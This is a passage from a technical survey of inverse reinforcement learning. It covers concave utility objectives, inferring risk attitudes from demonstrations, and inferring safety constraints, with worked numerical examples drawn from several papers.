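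*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) explains how an earlier method by Chen and colleagues makes inverse reinforcement learning practical for mean-field games. A candidate reward determines how the crowd behaves, and the crowd's behaviour in turn affects the reward, so computing both together is intractable. The method instead uses the crowd's distribution in the demonstrations, and its fitted parameters approach the best ones as the number of demonstrations grows. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adapt the entropy-based behavioural model to such games. These methods are designed for large populations and don't supply the missing finite-sample guarantee for a single decision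 maker with a concave objective.

### One run or the average of many

A policy's occupancy measure averages over all the runs that it might produce, but the people waiting for items experience only one of them. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish between two objectives. If $\hat d$ is the distribution of states or actions in an actual run, they are

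$$F(\mathbb{E}[\hat d]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)].$$

With an ordinary reward the two are equal, because $F$ is linear. With a concave $F$ the first is at least as large as the second, by Jensen's inequality. (Mutti and colleagues print the reverse inequality, which holds for convex functions.) This extends the earlier distinction between ex ante and ex post fairness to any concave objective.

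Suppose the decision maker gives each of three items to A with probability 2/3. A's expected share is two thirds, so the first objective reaches its maximum of about −1.91. But someone gets nothing in a third of all runs. Those runs score minus infinity, so the second objective, the average over runs, is also minus infinity. The fixed plan AAB scores −1.91 on both objectives.

If the score depends on average shares over $n$ runs, the two objectives move closer together as $n$ grows. Mutti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, optimising the wrong one costs at most

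$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $T$ is the length of a run, and $L$ limits how fast $F$ can change. The bound is loose. With 5 states, 10 steps, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it exceeds the largest possible difference in $F$ until $n$ is about 27,000. It also doesn't cover the logarithmic example, because a logarithm changes infinitely fast near zero.

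Their three small experiments are better evidence that the loss can matter when there is only one run. In the first, an agent had six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. A policy with memory of its past states achieved this every time, while the policy that was best on average chose at random and sometimes visited the states unevenly. In the second, an investor choosing between safe and risky assets did better by taking past luck into account. In the third, the agent had 12 steps to match an expert who spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another, and the policy with memory matched the expert exactly in every run.

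Memory helps, but Mutti and colleagues' exact solution to the single-run problem adds the full history to the state, which is practical only for short runs.

A longer run can also solve the problem, because the shares usually settle near their expected values, but this doesn't work if the shares are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a separate random choice for each item, A's discounted share typically differs from two thirds by about 11 percentage points, even if the process never ends.

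The order of a decision maker's choices is therefore evidence of their objective. Someone who cares about each group of three items will give A exactly two of them every time. Someone who cares only about the average may choose at random, and independent random choices give A exactly two items in a group only 44 per cent of the time. The probability of this happening in ten groups in a row is about 3 in 10,000. Çelikok and colleagues treat the record as a collection of state-action pairs drawn from the occupancy measure, which discards the order.

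### What an agent can do with a known function

Once $F$ is known, standard algorithms need some adjustment. Q-learning, for example, relies on a fixed reward, but here the reward depends on the policy.

Zahavy and colleagues get round this by treating optimisation as another game. A concave function is the lower envelope of its tangents, and each tangent can serve as an ordinary reward. One player chooses a tangent, and the other uses any reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for it. In the simplest version, the reward is the gradient at the average of all the policies so far.

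In the two-thirds example, suppose the agent has tried giving everything to A once and everything to B once. A's average share is a half, so the rewards for A and B are 4 and 2, and the next policy gives everything to A. Two of the three policies have then given everything to A, which makes the rewards equal. If the agent breaks the tie in A's favour, A's average share rises to three quarters, the rewards become about 2.7 and 4, and the next policy gives everything to B. The individual policies never settle, but their average approaches two thirds. Zahavy and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds the error is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, under conditions that include bounded gradients. Geist and colleagues show that fictitious play, a classic way of learning in games, is the same procedure as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm for concave functions. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement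 Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* proves a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ for another method, which avoids a computationally heavy step in each update.

How the agent implements this average matters a lot if there is only one run. If it picks one of its policies at random and follows it throughout, one person gets everything. It can instead calculate a stationary policy from the average occupancy measure, dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$, and draw a new action from it for each item. This is less extreme, but with three items, either A or B still gets nothing in a third of runs.

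Milosevic and Scherf argue that many existing actor-critic methods for neural networks need only a small change. These methods improve a policy in small steps, using an estimate of how good its actions are. At each step, the agent can use the gradient of $F$ at its current behaviour as a temporary reward. $F$ only has to be differentiable, but the agent may end up at a local optimum, as it may with an ordinary reward. They demonstrate this on a five-by-five grid, where two policies had to differ as much as possible from each other while staying close to an initial policy.

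The agent may also have to learn how its environment works. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) handles environments with many states if a small number of known features describe the transitions. Its algorithm estimates the transitions and its own occupancy measure, uses the gradient as a reward, and adds a bonus for actions whose consequences are uncertain. If it collects new trajectories for every update, the number it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error $\epsilon$ takes about 16 times as many. If it reuses old trajectories, halving the error takes only about four times as many, not counting a part of the error that depends on the class of policies.

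These guarantees cover only some fairness goals, because Lin and colleagues define $F$ as a sum of separate functions, one for the occupancy measure at each step. If the logarithmic objective is applied this way to two rounds, choosing at random in each round is optimal. The plan AB scores minus infinity because each person has no chance of getting the item in one of the rounds. A decision maker who cares about shares over both rounds needs a function that combines the rounds, or a tally in the state.

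What should an agent do if several functions fit the behaviour? Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst function in a given set. They write the functions as costs $f_\xi$ and solve

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\xi \in \Xi}\, f_\xi(d^{\pi_\theta}),$$

where $\theta$ now describes the policy, and $\Xi$ might contain all parameters within some distance of an estimate. Their main algorithm alternates between finding a bad $\xi$ for the current policy and improving the policy against it. If the cost is convex in the occupancy measure and strongly concave in $\xi$, it approaches a stationary point at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$. In experiments on exploration and on making a language model safer, their algorithms converged as the theory predicts.

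The inferred functions from the lost-deliveries example could form such a set, but they would first have to be made comparable. Adding 100 to one cost function doesn't change the behaviour it predicts, but it can make that function the worst in the set for every policy, so that the agent ignores the others. One remedy is to compare how far a policy falls short of the best possible score on each function. This cancels any added constant, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a shortfall on one function against a shortfall on another.

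## Inferring a utility of total reward

Some decision makers care only about the total reward from a run, but don't value every extra unit equally. They maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$, where $G$ is the total and $u$ is a curved utility function. In general, neither a Markov reward nor a function of the occupancy measure can represent this objective.

### Why the balance matters

Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their total reward, and they must choose between 50 for sure and a 40 per cent chance of 150. Their choice depends on how much they have already collected.

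| Balance before the choice | Utility of taking 50 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sqrt{50} = 7.07$ | $0.4\sqrt{150} = 4.90$ |
| 1,000 | $\sqrt{1050} = 32.40$ | $0.4\sqrt{1150} + 0.6\sqrt{1000} = 32.54$ |

The gamble is worth 60 on average, 10 more than the sure amount. At a balance of zero, the risk of ending up with nothing outweighs that advantage. Around a balance of 1,000, the square root is almost a straight line, so the option with the higher average is better. The preference switches at a balance of about 70.

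If the state doesn't include the balance, this person takes different actions in the same state. Suppose their balance is 0 on half of their visits to the state and 1,000 on the other half. They then gamble on half of their visits, and a Boltzmann model fitted to their choices represents them as indifferent.

An exponential utility, $u(G) = -e^{-cG}$, is an exception. A balance of $y$ multiplies the utility of every option by $e^{-cy}$, which never changes their order. So someone can dislike risk without their balance affecting their choices.

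### A model with a known reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the observed policy satisfies

$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[u\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t(s_t, a_t)\right)\right].$$

The process lasts $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The utility $u$ of total reward is continuous and strictly increasing, with $u(0) = 0$ and $u(H) = H$ to fix its scale. A straight line gives ordinary expected return, a concave curve describes someone who avoids risk, and a convex curve describes someone who seeks it. The learning agent already knows the reward and has to infer $u$, a problem that Lazzati and Metelli call utility learning. Assuming the reward is known is reasonable when it is money, but often not otherwise.

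To find the best policy for a given utility, the agent adds the running total $y$ to the state, as it would for an ex post fairness goal. It then receives a reward only at the last step, equal to $u(y + r_H)$. Bäuerle and Rieder proved in 2014 that an optimal policy needs no other information about the past. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with $H$, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of a small $\epsilon_0$. With five steps and $\epsilon_0 = 0.01$, this leaves about 500 possible totals.

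How much does a policy lose by ignoring the total? In one of their examples, the decision maker has an even chance of a reward of 1, and then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a 65 per cent chance of 1. Totals of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have utilities of 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.99. The best policy gambles only after an early win and scores 3.0 on average, while every policy that ignores the early reward scores 2.6. (Lazzati and Metelli put the difference at 0.5, but the equation that would make it 0.5 has no solution.)

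If every action has a predictable result, the utility $u$ does not affect the choice. The decision maker can pick a trajectory directly, and because $u$ is increasing, the trajectory with the largest total reward also has the largest utility. A record of such choices, however long, therefore contains no information about attitudes to risk.

### What one environment leaves open

Even with chance involved, many utilities usually explain the same behaviour. The feasible set now contains every $u$ for which the observed policy has the highest expected utility. If someone takes the 50 at a balance of 0 and the gamble at 1,000, the conditions are

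$$u(50) \ge 0.4\,u(150) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4\,u(1150) + 0.6\,u(1000) \ge u(1050).$$

The square root and $\log(1+G)$ each satisfy both. But at a balance of 100, someone whose utility is the square root takes the gamble, while someone whose utility is the logarithm takes the 50.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can spoil three uses of an inferred utility. The first is predicting behaviour in a new environment. In their example, one action leads to a total of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and the other leads to 0.25 or 0.75. The decision maker picks the wider gamble, which any increasing utility explains if $u(1) \ge u(0.25) + u(0.75)$. Then the second action changes to a 30 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise nothing. Two utilities from the feasible set now predict different choices:

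| $u(0.25)$ | $u(0.75)$ | $u(1)$ | Value of the first action | Value of the changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.597 |

The same thing can happen if the rewards change and the transitions stay as they were.

Imitation can fail even when the environment does not change. Suppose the options are a certain reward of 0.5, a 9 per cent chance of 1, and nothing, and the decision maker takes the 0.5. One feasible utility has $u(0.5) = 0.1$ and $u(1) \approx 1.11$, which makes the gamble equally good, so an agent that maximises this utility might gamble. If the true utilities are $u(0.5) = 1.099$ and $u(1) = 1.1$, the gamble is worth 0.099, and the agent loses 1 unit on a scale from 0 to 2 by taking it.

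An agent that only has to act in the original environment can avoid this problem by copying the behaviour. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proposes matching the distribution of the decision maker's total reward. Expected utility depends only on this distribution, so a perfect match is as good as the decision maker's own behaviour under every possible $u$. Matching gives the agent no guidance in a new environment, where the same distribution may be unattainable or far from the best available.

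The third use is scoring other people's behaviour as the decision maker would. If someone can choose a guaranteed total of 0, 1 or 2 and takes 2, every increasing utility explains the choice. The utility of 1 could be 0.1 or 1.1, so the agent cannot tell whether the decision maker would consider a total of 1 nearly worthless or more than half as good as 2.

### Recovering the whole curve

Observing behaviour in more environments reduces the ambiguity, since the utility must explain the behaviour in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only one utility remains if the agent sees all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible transition function and reward, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps.

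The proof uses the standard gamble, a classic way of measuring utility. It varies the probability of a gamble's better outcome until the decision maker is indifferent between the gamble and a certain amount. Three such probabilities give

$$\begin{aligned} u(1.5) &= q_1 H + (1-q_1)\,u(1),\\ u(1) &= q_2\,u(1.5) + (1-q_2)\,u(0.5),\\ u(0.5) &= q_3\,u(1). \end{aligned}$$

These are three linear equations in three unknowns. If $H = 2$ and the decision maker is indifferent at about 54, 57 and 71 per cent, the solution is $u(1) \approx 1.41$, which matches the curve $\sqrt{2G}$. The agent can then find the utility of any total above 1 by comparing it with a gamble between 1 and $H$, and of any total below 1 by comparing it with a gamble between 0 and 1. It cannot use a single, simpler gamble between 0 and $H$ in this construction, because both outcomes follow the same first action, which would have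 to earn 1 for a total of $H$ and 0 for a total of 0.

Real data fall far short of this. An observed choice shows only that one option was at least as good as the other, so it gives an inequality, not an equation. Finding one indifference probability to within a percentage point takes about seven well-chosen questions if the person never makes a mistake, and each probability fixes only one point on the curve. An interviewer could ask such questions about a few amounts, but a record of someone's ordinary behaviour is unlikely to contain the right gambles.

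Ordinary rewards can be much easier to identify if the decision maker follows the entropy-based model. The probability of each action then shows how much better it is than the alternatives, whereas a perfectly optimal decision maker reveals only which action is best. Under the entropy-based model, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which environments to choose so that the agent needs as few demonstrations as possible.

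### Testing a utility and finding one

Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for limited data from $N$ environments. Both first estimate the transition functions by sampling every action equally often in every state at every step. This requires a simulator or some other way to try any action in any state.

CATY-UL tests a candidate utility and answers yes or no:

1. Compute the total reward of each demonstration and average the candidate utility of these totals.
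2. Add the running total to the state, and find the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve.
3. Subtract the first number from the second to get the shortfall.
4. Add up the shortfalls from all environments, and accept the candidate if the sum is at most a chosen threshold $\Delta$.

With high probability, the algorithm accepts every candidate whose true shortfall is at most $\Delta - \epsilon$ and rejects every candidate whose shortfall exceeds $\Delta + \epsilon$. It may accept or reject candidates whose shortfall falls between these bounds.

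TRACTOR-UL produces a utility of its own:

1. Estimate how often the decision maker ends with each total, and start from any increasing curve.
2. Find the best policy for the current curve in each environment, and simulate it to see how often it ends with each total.
3. Raise the utility of totals that the decision maker reaches more often than this policy does, and lower the utility of totals that the decision maker reaches less often.
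4. Replace the result with the nearest curve that never decreases, has the correct endpoints and is nowhere steeper than a limit $L$.
5. Repeat from the second step, and finally return the average of all the curves.

Suppose the possible totals are 0, 50 and 150, and the decision maker takes the 50 in the earlier example. The algorithm starts with a linear utility, which gives the gamble an expected utility of 60 and the certain 50 a utility of 50. The simulated policy therefore takes the gamble, ending with 0 in 60 per cent of runs and 150 in 40 per cent. Subtracting the decision maker's frequencies from the policy's gives differences of 0.6, −1 and 0.4. With a step size of 10, the three utilities become −6, 60 and 146. The fourth step resets the endpoints to 0 and 150. The certain 50 and the gamble now both have an expected utility of 60.

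The table shows how much data the guarantees require, leaving out constants and logarithms. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.

| Task | Demonstrations per environment | Transition samples per environment |
|---|---|---|
| CATY-UL with one candidate | $N^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ | $N^2SAH^4/\epsilon^2$ |
| CATY-UL with several candidates, or TRACTOR-UL | $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$ | $N^2S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |

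TRACTOR-UL also needs on the order of $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$ iterations to find a utility whose total shortfall is at most $\epsilon$. This assumes that the true utility is no steeper than $L$ and that the fourth step is exact.

With one environment, five steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first row comes to 2,500 demonstrations and the second to 6.25 million even if $L = 1$. Adding a second environment narrows the feasible set but also multiplies the second row's demonstrations per environment by 16, because the errors from the environments add up. These are worst-case guarantees, so the algorithms may work with much less data, but few people could provide even 2,500 demonstrations.

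### What 15 people said they would do

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would act in a five-step problem with four levels. Everyone started at Medium and knew all the probabilities and payments. The table shows the payments in euros.

| Action | Low | Medium | High | Top | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 30 | 100 | 500 | None |
| Climb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One-third chance of moving up, except at Top |
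| Cash in | 0 | 60 | 200 | 1,000 | One-fifth chance of moving down, except at Low |

The participants chose an action in 33 situations, each with a given level, step and amount earned so far. Ten participants had a non-Markov policy, meaning that their choice at a given level and step depended on how much they had earned.

This shows that past earnings can affect people's plans even in a small problem, but not how often they do. Even for a random sample, 10 out of 15 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 38 to 88 per cent, and these participants were lab members who already understood decision processes. A careless answer could also look like dependence on earnings. Asking about the same situation with several balances may have suggested to the participants that the balance should matter.

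Such dependence also does not show that people maximise a utility of their total. Lazzati and Metelli examined this by computing how far each participant's policy fell short of the highest possible expected utility under several utility curves. One curve was based on the participant's own answers to eight standard-gamble questions, such as what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as €30 for sure.

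| Utility | Average shortfall (%) |
|---|---|
| Square of the total | 45 |
| Total | 28 |
| Participant's own curve | 22 |
| Square root of the total | 13 |

The square root seems to fit best, but most of its apparent improvement over the total could come from the measure, which favours concave curves. Someone who takes €50 when they could have had €100 for certain falls short by 50 per cent on the total, 75 per cent on its square and only 29 per cent on its square root, although this mistake has nothing to do with risk. If all the shortfalls on the total came from such mistakes, switching to the square root would reduce the average shortfall from 28 to about 16 per cent.

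Another difficulty for the model is that people's own curves fit their plans worse than one curve for everyone. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude to single gambles consistently over several steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this problem. The policies of two participants were within about 1 per cent of the best under all four curves, so they provide almost no evidence about attitudes to risk. Lazzati and Metelli also ran TRACTOR-UL on another participant's answers from three different starting curves, and the results had similar shapes but different positions.

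The model also assumes that only money earned since the start of the task counts, which needs checking. A participant who has €20,000 in savings and applies the square root to everything they own would accept the earlier gamble between €150 and nothing even before earning anything. If they refuse it, either they keep the task separate from their savings or they dislike risk more than the square root implies. A learning agent that doesn't know which is true will misjudge what they would do with larger sums.

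### Other models of risk

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in 2017. They model a decision maker who uses a coherent risk metric, which scores a gamble by its expected cost under the worst of a set of probability distributions. One example is the average of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. They infer only the risk metric when the costs are known, and both when they aren't. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) extends the approach to nested stages of decisions. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the environments in this work are less general than a Markov decision process, because at each stage the randomness is the same for all states and actions.

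Coherent metrics also cannot explain the switch in the square-root example. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome changes a coherent metric by that amount, so someone who uses one to choose between the 50 and the gamble must make the same choice at every balance.

Ratliff and Mazumdar instead start from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they fit the parameters of the decision maker's value function by gradient descent. In their behavioural model, the probability of each action depends only on the state, so the model can't represent the switch either unless the state includes the balance.

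Lazzati and Metelli object to adding the balance to the state and keeping these older methods, because the state space would become too large and a behavioural model designed for the original states may not be realistic for the new ones. Their own rounding method largely answers the first objection when the reward is known. Assessing the second requires evidence about people, and the 15 participants provide little of it.

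### Risk and time preference together

An automated investment manager, or robo-adviser, needs an estimate of how much risk its client will accept. *Robo-advising* (2019) describes one that learns an investor's risk tolerance from their portfolio choices. The robo-adviser weighs the value of asking the investor to choose against the time they would spend choosing.

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, also infer how the client values the future. At every moment the client decides what share $\alpha$ of their wealth $X$ to hold in a stock, with the rest in a bond, and how much $c$ to spend. They maximise

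$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \beta_t\, U_1(c_t)\,dt + \beta_T\, U_2(X_T)\right],$$

where $U_1$ is the utility of spending, $U_2$ is the utility of final wealth, and $\beta_t$ is the weight on time $t$. The weights need not fall exponentially. They could, for example, be higher in the years when a child is at university.

Cao and colleagues prove that the client's complete policy determines both utilities and the discounting, up to scale and zero point. Suppose the stock's expected return is $\mu$, its volatility is $\sigma$ and the bond's return is $r$. At the final date, the share in the stock satisfies

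$$\alpha_T(x) = -\frac{U_2'(x)}{x\,U_2''(x)} \cdot \frac{\mu - r}{\sigma^2},$$

which reveals the curvature of $U_2$ at every level of wealth $x$. The client spends until an extra unit of spending is worth as much as an extra unit of wealth, so their spending then reveals $U_1$. Changes in the policy over time reveal the discounting. The theorem requires, among other things, that the policy is smooth, that the client always holds some stock, and that their holding stays below a fixed limit.

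If $U_2(x) = x^\theta/\theta$ and the client only cares about final wealth, a single number is enough:

$$\theta = 1 - \frac{\mu - r}{\alpha\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the stock's expected return is 2 percentage points above the bond's and its volatility is 20 per cent. A client who holds only the stock has $\theta = 0.5$, a square-root utility function. A client with 80 per cent in the stock is more cautious and has $\theta = 0.375$.

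This result is much stronger than the one for a choice between two actions, because the client can adjust the share by any small amount. The share they pick therefore gives an equation, whereas accepting or refusing a gamble gives only an inequality. But the equation also depends on the client's beliefs. If the client who holds only the stock expects it to beat the bond by 4 points, their true $\theta$ is 0, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. A robo-adviser that uses the 2-point figure will treat this optimism as risk tolerance and recommend too much stock whenever its own forecast is high.

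The theorem also assumes that the robo-adviser sees what the client would do at every time and level of wealth. For data from actual trajectories, Cao and colleagues use a simpler model with an exponential discount factor $\rho$ and a utility with parameters $\theta$. They choose $\rho$ and $\theta$ to make the client's recorded actions most probable under the entropy-based behavioural model. The likelihood is concave near the true values, so a gradient method will find them quickly if it starts close enough, but it may fail if it starts far away. Cao and colleagues report good results on two standard investment problems.

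This simpler model applies the utility to the reward at each step and adds up the results, so its objective is additive. Someone who takes the square root of each reward separately compares 7.07 with 4.90 whatever their balance, so they never take the gamble. The continuous-time model lets past gains affect later choices, but only because wealth is part of the state.

### When the reward is also unknown

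Lazzati and Metelli leave the joint inference of reward and utility to future work. If the agent sees someone refuse the gamble once, at a balance of 0, it can't tell whether they take the square root of each reward or of the total. At a balance of 1,000, the two explanations predict different choices, so it helps to observe the same decision after different amounts of past reward.

Comparisons between sequences that involve no risk could help too, because they depend on the reward but not on the utility. A complete ranking of such sequences usually determines the return up to scale and zero point, by Skalse and Abate's theorem on attitudes to risk. A learning agent could therefore infer the reward from choices without risk and then the utility from choices between gambles. But nobody can rank every sequence, and any error in the inferred reward will affect the inferred utility. For example,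 if the agent overestimates how much someone wants a prize, it will attribute their refusal to gamble for it to caution.

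## Inferring safety constraints and rules about history

People can also be cautious by following rules. A driver may keep to the speed limit however late they are, and a nurse may refuse to enter a ward before washing their hands. The driver's rule limits what may happen at any moment, while the nurse's depends on what happened earlier. Both kinds of rule are hard to infer, because a record of someone who follows a rule contains no examples of them breaking it.

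### Why a penalty does not replace a limit

In a constrained MDP, every state-action pair has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the decision maker solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \epsilon.$$

Costs are never negative, so if $\epsilon = 0$, the limit is hard and rules out every step that has a cost. If $\epsilon > 0$, the limit is soft and allows some of these steps.

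Suppose someone chooses once between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action with neither. The limit on expected cost is 0.3. If they take the risk with probability $x$, both the expected reward and the expected cost are $x$, so the best policy takes the risk 30 per cent of the time.

If a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost replaces the limit, the score becomes $x - \lambda x = (1-\lambda)x$. The best policy always takes the risk if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never takes it if $\lambda$ is above 1. When $\lambda$ is 1, every policy scores zero, so taking the risk every time is as good as taking it 30 per cent of the time.

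A weight of 1 is also the critical value for every other limit between 0 and 1, so the limit can't be inferred from the weight. The critical weight also depends on the reward. If the reward for the risky action rises to 2, an agent with the limit still takes the risk 30 per cent of the time, but an agent with a penalty of 1 now takes it every time.

Hard limits are easier to imitate, since any penalty weight above 1 produces the right policy for a limit of zero. But a weight of 1.5 fails when the reward rises to 2, so an agent that has learned a prohibition as a finite penalty may break it when the reward is higher than in the demonstrations.

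### Inferring a constraint from what someone avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from a demonstrator's behaviour. The learning agent usually knows the reward and the transition function. If the demonstrator never did something that would have earned more reward, the agent concludes that a constraint ruled it out.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward, and that a set of constraints $C$ removes some trajectories altogether:

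$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } C \text{ permits } \xi, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ permitted by } C} e^{R(\xi')}.$$

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so $C$ affects their probability only through $Z(C)$. The best constraint is the one that rules out the most probability mass without ruling out any demonstration.

For example, a traveller can reach the station by a shortcut across a square (reward −2), by the main street (−3) or by a detour (−5). They take the main street on all ten trips.

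| Forbidden routes | Probability of the main street on one trip | Probability on all ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 1 in 720,000 |
| Detour | 27% | 1 in 510,000 |
| Shortcut | 88% | 28% |
| Shortcut and detour | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the shortcut explains nearly all of the demonstrations, but forbidding the detour as well fits them even better. Scobee and Sastry warn that an unrestricted search will always end up forbidding every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations.

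They therefore add one simple constraint at a time, which forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment:

1. For each candidate, compute the share of trajectories that would violate it under the current model.
2. Discard candidates that any demonstration violates, and add the one with the largest share.
3. Stop when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by no more than a threshold.

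This greedy procedure isn't always optimal, but two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair would remove. For longer lists, the guarantee never falls below 63 per cent.

In the example, forbidding the shortcut reduces the divergence from 1.35 to 0.13, and forbidding the detour as well reduces it to zero. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the method would forbid the detour too. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of trips, so the method would give the same answer after ten trips as after a thousand.

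### Untried or forbidden?

A simple check is to calculate how likely an option's absence from the data would be if the option were allowed. With no constraints, the model predicts that the traveller will take the shortcut on 71 per cent of trips, so the chance of ten trips without it is about 5 in a million. Once the model forbids the shortcut, it predicts the detour on 12 per cent of trips, and the chance of ten trips without a detour is 28 per cent. Ten trips therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the detour is also forbidden. The chance of seeing no detour falls below 5 per cent only after 24 trips.

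The check depends on having the right reward. A traveller who dislikes crowds may avoid the square even though nothing forbids crossing it. An interviewer can test for this by raising the stakes, for instance by asking whether the traveller would cross the square to catch the last train. A traveller who says yes was weighing a dislike of crowds against other goals.

In Scobee and Sastry's experiments, the algorithm missed a real constraint and inferred false ones. Given 100 demonstrations in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, it found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed another forbidden action, a diagonal move away from the goal, because demonstrators would rarely have used that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false.

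They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward by inverse reinforcement learning from earlier walks without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but also marked three free squares as obstacles.

This method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the traveller crosses the square even once, the algorithm can never forbid crossing it. For the same reason, the method cannot learn soft limits. The decision maker who takes the risk 30 per cent of the time demonstrates both taking and avoiding it, so the algorithm finds no constraint.

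The trajectory formula is exact only if actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain environments by using the causal version of the entropy-based model. Its algorithm also estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates, without increasing the computational complexity. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same likelihood but uses a neural network to determine which state-action pairs are permissible, so the method also works when states and actions are continuous.

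### Several tasks and unknown rewards

Demonstrations of a single task often fit several possible constraints, even with unlimited data. If the shortcut crosses both a square and a bridge, forbidding either one explains why the traveller avoids it. If the best route to the market uses the bridge but not the square, watching the traveller go there can show which one is forbidden. In 2023, Konwoo Kim, Gokul Swamy and colleagues used this idea in a method that looks for one constraint that explains demonstrations of several tasks. Using several tasks helps because a constraint that forbids everything absent from one task's demonstrations will usually conflict with the demonstrations of another. They tested the method on simulated control tasks.

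Also in 2023, David Lindner and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent knows the reward. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so if two policies stay within a limit, any mixture of them does too. An agent that knows only that the demonstrations are safe can therefore use any mixture of the demonstrated policies.

This approach can handle the soft limit of 0.3. Suppose one demonstrator earns a reward of 1 from the risky action and takes it 30 per cent of the time, while another loses reward from it and never takes it. The agent can conclude that every probability from 0 to 30 per cent is safe, which is exactly the range the limit allows. If the demonstrators had taken the risk only 10 and 20 per cent of the time, the agent would have stayed between those figures, which is safe but more restrictive than necessary. Lindner and colleagues prove that the policies in the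 inferred set are safe even if the demonstrators were not optimal, and that the set approaches the true safe set as near-optimal demonstrations accumulate.

### The set of feasible costs

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) describes all the cost functions that would make the observed policy optimal while treating as few actions as possible as violations. Each action falls into one of three groups. Rewards and costs in the table include everything that follows the action.

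| Action | Reward compared with the demonstrator's policy | Cost compared with the demonstrator's policy |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator takes it | Not used | Must be equal |
| The demonstrator avoids it | Higher | Must be higher |
| The demonstrator avoids it | Equal or lower | Must be equal or lower |

The shortcut belongs in the second row and the detour in the third, so this rule leaves the detour open. The shortcut's cost could still be 1 or 100, because the behaviour shows only that it was too high.

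Unlike the table, their informal explanation also counts a route as a violation if it is exactly as rewarding as the demonstrator's but the demonstrator doesn't use it. Someone choosing between two equally good routes may just have a habit, so it is safer to use the table.

If the limit is soft, Yue and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, because the first row can fail otherwise. Under the 30 per cent policy, for example, the demonstrator takes both actions, so the first row would require them to have equal costs, although one has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.

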